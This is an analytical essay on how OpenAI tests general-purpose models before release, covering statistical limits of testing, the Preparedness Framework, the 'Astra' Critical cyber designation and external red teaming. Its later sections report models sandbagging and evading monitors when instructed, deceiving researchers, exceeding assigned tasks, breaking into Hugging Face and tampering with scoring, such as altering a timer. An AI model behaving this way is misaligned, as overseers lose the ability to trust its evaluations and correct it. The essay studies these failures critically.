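# OpenAI's rationale for pre-deployment testing of general-purpose models

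## Why a general-purpose model cannot be tested like a product with one use

Pre-deployment testing is all the testing a developer does on an AI model before people outside the company can use it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, or restricting who gets access. Much of the testing consists of evaluations, in which testers give the model a series of tasks and score what it does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of AI companies' published safety policies by the research organization METR, reports that companies typically run evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards, and try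 to draw out everything the model can do.

A general-purpose model is hard to test because it has no stated job. An engineer who tests a car brake knows what the brake is for and can list the conditions it must handle, such as the car's weight and speed, a wet road, and hot pads. The maker of an insulin pump can say which patients will use it and how. Passing a test then shows that the product does its job under those conditions. By contrast, users can apply a general-purpose model to almost anything. The same model may draft a lease and answer a question about a child's fever, though nobody at OpenAI specified either task. OpenAI still releases such models, and over the years it has built up an argument for why its testing justifies doing so.

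### What a clean test result shows

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real model.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/10,000, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the company cannot establish that from this test. At the upper bound, a billion uses would bring about 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the company would need about three billion trials without a failure.

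The formula assumes the favourable case, in which the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind no tester thought of, and that the model fails on one in ten of those and never on anything else. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, more than three times the upper bound the formula gives. A billion uses would bring a million failures, yet the 10,000 trials would find none, however often they were repeated. Brake engineers can measure the roads to check whether their test conditions match, but nobody has a list of an open-ended model's uses to compare the tests against, and those uses keep changing after release.

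Some users also look for failures on purpose, which no random sample captures. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no tester, however skilled, can draw out a model's capabilities and risks the way people on the internet will after release, so a company has to assume that others will get further than it did.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, separates four claims that people base on the same figure of 10,000 clean tests: the testers saw no failure, the model passed the test suite, the system will not fail in deployment, and the system cannot fail. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. The tests establish the first two. The third depends on how closely the tests resemble real use, and that resemblance is missing for a general-purpose model. No number of clean tests could establish the fourth.

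### The objection: no scope, no safety test

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that nobody should build such systems at all. Most of their paper is about ideology. It traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything that exists, to seven movements they call the "TESCREAL bundle", including transhumanism and effective altruism, and through those to twentieth-century eugenics. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, disputes this history on the grounds that many people accept one of these ideas and reject others.

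In their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They extend this criticism from hypothetical AGI to products already in use, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). An unscoped system has no defined set of uses or conditions against which to test it. Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-scoped systems instead.

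The "thus" in that phrase is open to question. If a system has no scope, nobody can demonstrate that it is safe, but it does not follow that the system does harm. An untested brake may work perfectly well. Safety engineers would answer that the manufacturer has the burden of proof and that an untested brake does not go on a car. The objection is serious if "unsafe" is read by that standard.

The engineering argument comes from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom Gebru and Torres cite. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses the standard definitions of a hazard, as a condition that can lead to harm, and of its risk, as a combination of probability and severity. Assessors cannot estimate either one well without knowing where and how people will use the system. Developers of self-driving cars therefore specify an operational design domain,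 the conditions in which the car is designed to work properly, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and no procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Developers of general models have not defined an operational design domain, and Khlaaf concludes that without one, the models have so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that evaluating their safety is "intractable".

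Khlaaf's sample risk assessment includes an entry for a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data represents some groups of patients poorly, the trigger is a patient whose skin is not white, and the effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable. An assessor can write that entry because the program is designed to spot skin cancer. Someone might also upload a photograph of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot, but assessors will consider that hazard only if they think of it. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, from conservation to defence, and asks assessors to cross them with the kinds of people involved, the interfaces, the groups at risk and the assets at stake. A general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

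Khlaaf had experience of this difficulty from working on a hazard analysis of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. OpenAI's Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), gave some of the findings, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the method. Codex had a much narrower purpose than today's chatbots. Even so, the team wrote that the hazards and failure modes of machine-learning models are often poorly understood, so it began by measuring what Codex could do and worked from there towards possible harms. One finding was that a single word in the request often decided whether Codex produced correct code. If so, testers face the sampling problem even here, because they can infer rather little about one wording from a pass on another. In the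 2023 paper, Khlaaf counted this earlier work among the attempts that fell short, since it left unclear how to do such an assessment across many applications.

Neither text is directed only at OpenAI. Gebru and Torres name the company repeatedly. According to *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's digest of their paper, they quote the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, recount the company's founding and report the low pay of Kenyan workers who labelled data for its filters. But their example of an unscoped system is Galactica, a model from Meta, which advertised it for summarizing papers, solving mathematics problems and more. The model's public demo lasted three days. Khlaaf's 2023 paper lists OpenAI's GPT-3 alongside Claude, LaMDA, Bard and Stable Diffusion, but does not name OpenAI.

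Khlaaf's position is also milder than Gebru and Torres's. Khlaaf thinks it is unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task, and wants developers and auditors to assess each application in its own domain. This works for a hospital that buys a model to summarize patient notes, because the hospital can say what the model is for. It works much less well for ChatGPT, because users choose the purpose after release and have no reason to tell anyone.

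### OpenAI's reply in outline

OpenAI decides what to test by starting from possible harms rather than possible uses. A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with a model, and by which steps. Testers can then check whether the model can carry out the dangerous steps, without listing everything people might do with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example. The company had concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Because this threshold specifies an ability and the conditions for it, a team can build a test for it much as it would for a brake. Such thresholds are the core of the Preparedness Framework,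 OpenAI's rules for when a dangerous capability must hold up a release. OpenAI (2026) calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Codex team had also started with capabilities and then considered harms. This approach is limited because a threat model covers only harms that somebody has already described. OpenAI's thresholds concern only the most serious harms, so they don't cover the photograph of the mole.

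To cover what remains, OpenAI brings in outside experts to look for faults that its own tests miss, a practice called external red teaming. It also releases models in steps, so that use reveals faults no tester found. Stepwise release eases the sampling problem described above, because real requests show what people actually do with the model, and there are vastly more of them than any company could stage. The problem remains, though, because the first users may differ from later ones and people go on finding new uses. By this stage, failures also affect real users or third parties.

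OpenAI presents testing as one of several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes these layers: containing models in isolated computing environments during research; testing and closely monitoring them while only the company's own staff and systems use them; and guarding against misuse and misbehaviour after release. The last layer suggests that OpenAI does not expect its tests to catch every problem.

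### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have a more demanding standard, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) says that such cases have been used for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. The context is an important part of the definition. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, say that every safety case should describe the deployment domain and the constraints of the environment, as Khlaaf also requires.

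OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of the most advanced models by rewarding it for success. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

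This is a real concession, but it concerns a different problem from the one critics raise. OpenAI says that each new model may behave in ways its predecessors did not, a problem that better science might one day reduce. Khlaaf objects that nobody has said what the model is for, which would remain a problem even if researchers understood the model perfectly. Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, touches on both problems in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long explains that a safety argument normally covers particular conditions and intended use, but not adversarial use, and that anyone who applies the method to a highly capable AI system immediately encounters unsolved scientific problems.

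Westover (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that if regulators demanded such cases today, companies under pressure to keep going would produce confusing ones and carry on with a stamp of approval.

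OpenAI's September text is about training, where the missing context is less of a problem. During a training run, the company chooses the tasks, tools and computers and decides who has access, so it can at least write down the conditions a safety case has to cover. After the model is publicly released, its users make most of those choices.

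## The Preparedness Framework: capability thresholds as conditions for release

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, named four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without people (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the model rated medium or below with safeguards, and it could not continue developing a model that still rated critical with them.

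On the cybersecurity scale, a model rated medium might halve the time a skilled attacker needs for key tasks. A model rated high could find a valuable flaw in a well-defended system and show how to exploit it without human help. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris AI summit, still gave the "medium" rule as current policy. OpenAI dropped the rule two months later.

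### What changed in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two capability levels, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and a model that has it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in running the work.

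OpenAI also dropped the rating with safeguards in place. It now considers rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model flawed. It doesn't explain why, but a model trained to refuse will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge even though the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets past the refusal. OpenAI now assesses how well each safeguard works instead. This is better science, but it makes the rule harder to check, because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't set a level on a scale, as "medium or below" did.

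In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also explained that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated tests that can keep up. Some older commitments became weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but under the 2025 text, outside evaluation takes place only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI also gave less priority to the safety drills it had planned to hold about once a year, preferring to test its safeguards continuously by attacking them.

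### Which harms count

OpenAI now measures three areas of capability at every release the framework covers, and calls them Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability belongs on the list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, leads to severe harm.
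2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale given above.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

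The fifth criterion determines how the framework fits with the rest of OpenAI's rationale. The company can repair most faults after releasing a model and seeing what goes wrong, but that doesn't work if the first failure is an epidemic. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, saying that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks but that new ones may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. The criterion can also exclude a harm that builds up slowly among millions of users, even one that injures thousands of people, on the assumption that OpenAI would notice in time and correct the model.

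The second criterion is also awkward, because being hard to measure doesn't make a risk smaller. OpenAI puts some hard-to-measure risks in a second list, the Research Categories, and promises to develop threat models and tests for them. They include a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own, its ability to undermine its safeguards, and sandbagging, which means doing worse on a safety test than under real conditions. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to this list, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons requires access to classified information.

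OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that many of the challenges persuasion poses need society-wide solutions, and that the risks do not fit the criteria. It said it would address them through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The fifth seems most likely, since propaganda usually takes time and opponents can answer it. But elections are hard to rerun, and in 2023 OpenAI had described a "high" persuasion model as one that could "dramatically affect elections". Harmful manipulation is still a risk area in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document that explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law.

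### One model's way to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model meant for outside users. It also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are much more capable than earlier systems. Existing models are covered too if their conditions of use change a lot, for instance because OpenAI publishes their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

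OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. These measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, because testers cannot have a model build an actual weapon. The biological tests cover five stages: developing the idea, acquiring an agent, multiplying it, formulating it and releasing it. They include questions such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

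The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders who review the evidence and advise management. If the model stayed below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. It can also find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The SAG also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its finding.

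If the SAG finds High capability, it needs a second document, the Safeguards Report, before it can recommend release. The report lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI might argue that the model would refuse to help a would-be poisoner even under pressure, that monitoring would catch the person in time, or that only trusted customers have access. If the risk is that the model misbehaves by itself, OpenAI might argue that it reliably follows instructions or lacks the permissions to do damage. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

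The procedure depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or need to be asked differently. An unchanged model can also do more as people improve scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work in steps.

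Suppose the indicative threshold on a test is 60%, OpenAI's testers get the model to 45%, and OpenAI releases it. A year later somebody writes a scaffold that adds 20 points, and the same model now scores 65%. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. OpenAI writes that it accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as techniques improve, but the framework gives no figure for the margin.

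### Astra and the Critical threshold

The upper threshold first became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After testing its unreleased model Astra for a few days, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. A preliminary score is a lower bound on capability, so OpenAI was right to assume that a model scoring close enough to the threshold may exceed it. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

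On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework, because it needed a broader approach. The framework only partly explains the slowdown. OpenAI gave two reasons: the signs of Critical capability in Astra, and the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later account, the two-week pause followed that incident.

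OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In an assessment led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system after starting with an ordinary user's rights.

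The threshold requires such attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but these examples cover only a few. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or chose the stricter label when in doubt. The 2023 wording required working exploits "across all software projects", a standard Astra might well not have met.

In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests worded to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters and monitors backed up the refusals. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

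OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The most worrying result, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past them. That affects both the monitoring, which is one of the safeguards, and the capability tests, which are valid only if the model is trying. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions, and that without them it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

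Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt Astra's development in the ordinary sense. It held back the largest run and many other workloads, and let those that met the new controls continue. Its best defence is that it had specified the controls by the time it designated the model Critical, and had restarted the large run under them on 28 August, four days before the designation. But the framework also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical, and its detailed appendix describes safeguards for High capability only. Without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether Astra's safeguards met one.

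The second statement is that OpenAI expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any of its models reached Critical capability. It did not make the update in time. The definition it applied to Astra in August is almost word for word the April 2025 one, and on 18 August OpenAI was still promising an update. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment, but the lack of an update still matters because an update would have been the natural place to set out the missing standard.

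OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. On 28 September it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for training. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a new Model Spec and an account of how the company detects misbehaving models, but no new Preparedness Framework.

### How far the framework binds OpenAI

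*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) classifies the framework's provisions by what they require, encourage or allow. It concludes that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive release even very dangerous systems.

The framework's text supports critics on the chief executive's power. Management appoints the SAG's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. OpenAI notes that the SAG cannot "filibuster". Management may also accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Only the board can overrule management, and the board belongs to the same company. The narrow coverage is deliberate, since OpenAI wrote the five criteria to pick out a few extreme risks and handles others elsewhere. The framework may still change what OpenAI does, even though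 OpenAI can override it. OpenAI lost time and money in the August slowdown, even if the framework was only part of the reason for it.

The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Zach Stein-Perlman complain that the assurance OpenAI offers is vague. They have a point, because OpenAI never states how much remaining risk is acceptable, and it describes the safeguards in its appendix as illustrations rather than a checklist. The SAG could therefore accept evidence in a Safeguards Report that another group of experts would reject. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody knows how to reliably estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, but the public still has to rely on the judgement of the people who apply the rule.

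The 2023 version of the framework gave the technical work to the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team and split its tasks among other teams, but OpenAI denies disbanding it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

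The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

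The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an attacker can use another. But the conditions get easier to meet as the rival gets more reckless. If a competitor has already given everyone a dangerous tool, a second one adds little to overall risk, and a company needs very few safeguards to be more protective than a rival with none. OpenAI wrote the third condition to prevent "a race to the bottom", yet several companies with the same clause could still weaken their safeguards in turn, each staying slightly stricter than the one that moved before it. Under the second condition, outsiders should at least hear about any use of the clause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August posts on Astra or in *Path to Astra*.

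The best evidence that OpenAI will give up a release came later in September, when the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that it had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

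OpenAI's decision not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it takes its safety rules seriously. But these deception tests fall outside the framework's Tracked Categories, which measure what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. Deception concerns what a model tends to do, and the framework covers it only indirectly, through a Research Category and as evidence about safeguards once a model has reached High or Critical capability. The 2025 text sets no threshold for deception, so readers cannot use it to find which standard the model failed to meet.

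## External red teaming: what outside testers add and what limits them

OpenAI relies on outside testers to look for harms that its thresholds don't cover. It began using these testers in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image generator.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outside testers. They find new risks, especially when a model can do something its predecessors couldn't. They also look for weaknesses in safeguards. Testers of DALL-E found a type of request that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Outsiders also bring knowledge of regional politics, law or medicine that the company may lack. Scientists, for example, assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. Finally, independent testers increase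 trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

OpenAI can gain expertise in chemistry by hiring a chemist for a week, but independence is harder to secure because it depends on who chooses the chemist, what the contract forbids and who decides what to publish.

OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from third-party assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that in third-party assessment, outside organizations measure a model's capabilities with their own methods or review the methods OpenAI used. Critics make similar complaints about both red teaming and third-party assessment.

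### How a campaign works

OpenAI staff begin a red teaming campaign by reviewing early test results, past problems and likely uses, writing threat models, and choosing the areas to test. Each area should ideally come with a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The choice of areas determines which outside testers are needed. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, expertise in misleading images and bias was more important. Outside testers can add to the list of areas or refine it after OpenAI writes the first version.

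Testing GPT-4o, released in May 2024, required a particularly varied group because the model could listen and speak. According to its system card, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. If each tester worked in one language, that averages little more than two testers per language, with fewer for the rarer languages because more testers would have worked in English.

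OpenAI also set up a standing pool of experts, the Red Teaming Network, in 2023. In its call for applicants, OpenAI (2023) listed fields from anthropology to finance and did not require experience with AI. The company pays members for their work and chooses which members to invite to each project. It said that even five hours a year from a member would be valuable.

Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model testers will see. A version without safeguards can reveal risks early, but it is awkward to use and differs from what the public will get. A nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards hold, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement used in production. Only the released product has all of these protections, but users already have access to it by then.

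Testers get instructions, which may be as loose as "explore" or may specify a threat model and a format for the results. They also need an interface. An API lets them run many tests automatically, while a chat window shows them what an ordinary user would see. To test o3 and o4-mini in 2025, OpenAI used a third kind, which showed answers from several unnamed models side by side. Testers had to create conversations with images in which at least one answer seemed unsafe, and then pick the least safe answer. OpenAI converted their choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. It reports in the system card for the two models that testers tended to find them safer than o1, and all three safer than GPT-4o. The scores rank the models but don't give a failure rate for any of them.

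Testers record each finding in a standard format: what they asked, what the model answered, the type of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. OpenAI then separates the findings that plainly break an existing policy from those that no policy covers. For the second group, it has to decide whether to write a policy or change how the model should behave.

OpenAI turns some testers' findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. For DALL-E 3, it took testers' prompts about misinformation, sexual content and self-harm and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it acceptably. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, which led OpenAI to build tests of whether one model could hide a message that another could read.

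While testing spoken conversation with GPT-4o, red teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. This creates a risk of fraud, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that it was also wrong behaviour for the product, because the assistant is supposed to use only a few preset voices. Those presets gave OpenAI a clear standard to check against. According to the system card, the company built a separate classifier that compares the outgoing voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking, and blocks the output if they don't match. OpenAI also built evaluations to detect such deviations, and used the testers' range of voices and accents to check how well the model served different speakers.

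The voice fault supports the case for outside testing, since no text-based test could have found it. It was also easy to turn into a test, because a voice either matches the preset or doesn't. Other faults have no reference like the preset to compare against. OpenAI can also overrule testers who are right, as it did before an April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

### Why a campaign cannot show that no faults remain

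One saved conversation can prove that a model has a fault, but neither a red-teaming campaign nor 10,000 clean trials can prove that none remain. Testers could try to estimate how many faults they missed the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 faults and a second team, working separately, finds 30, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team found a third of the faults on the second team's list. If it also found a third of all the faults, there are 120 in total. Together the teams have found 60, so about 60 remain.

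The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is least reliable for the obscure faults that testers most need to find.

Automated tests based on old findings don't solve this either. In OpenAI's tests on a set of attacks collected from human red teamers, o3 scored 1, the maximum, compared with 0.97 for o1. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the weaknesses people had already reported, but much weaker evidence about what the next tester will find.

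Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, acknowledge several limits of external red teaming. Models and products change often after release, so a finding can go out of date, and a new version may have risks nobody has looked for. Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which is one reason to turn the results into reusable tests. Testers have to read disturbing material and think like attackers. If their discoveries leak, they could help real attackers, and early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

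A shortage of expertise is the limit most likely to get worse, because as models improve, fewer people can tell whether an answer is dangerous or merely sounds impressive. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model trained to answer any request, and to score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Specialists can judge whether a protocol is correct, but they may misjudge how a novice would understand it.

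OpenAI hopes that AI can take over some of the red teaming. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes training one model to attack another, with rewards both for succeeding and for differing from earlier attempts. OpenAI added the second reward because automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that failed. Each automated attempt takes far less effort, but OpenAI still has to specify what counts as a successful attack, and nobody had specified the voice imitation fault.

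### The dispute over time and access

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report suggests that the launch date had priority, but it doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the 100 outside testers, because the tests it described were mainly the company's own.

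The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. TechBriefly (2025) reported that testers had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, testers with only a few days would have missed them.

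Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That answer is reasonable for known faults, which a computer can check overnight, but weak for the faults that outside testers are there to discover.

METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says it received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. It worked on earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, and OpenAI shared only a subset of its internal results. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tried o3 only with simple scaffolds and expected more effort to bring out higher performance, which makes its results a lower bound.

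Even so, METR found that o3 tried to get a good score by cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, which was to speed up a piece of software, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that tests run only after training has finished provide limited assurance, and that a model could hide its abilities without leaving any sign in its output.

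By June 2026, METR had much better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. But METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's measurement of Sol's ability therefore depended heavily on how it detected cheating and counted those attempts. More time and access would help with that, but they would not settle how to interpret a score obtained by cheating.

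### Who sets the terms

OpenAI chooses its outside testers, decides what they may see and usually approves what they publish. METR's post on Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 define the output of unreleased models, and any work testers produce with those models, as confidential. One excerpt lets researchers publish without approval if their results come from the publicly available version. Under that rule, a tester who found a serious fault before release might not be able to describe it freely until the public was exposed to it.

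OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the result. It also says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's post on Sol supports this claim, since OpenAI approved a text that reported a record rate of cheating. Readers can't see whether OpenAI has withheld anything. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI judges what is relevant.

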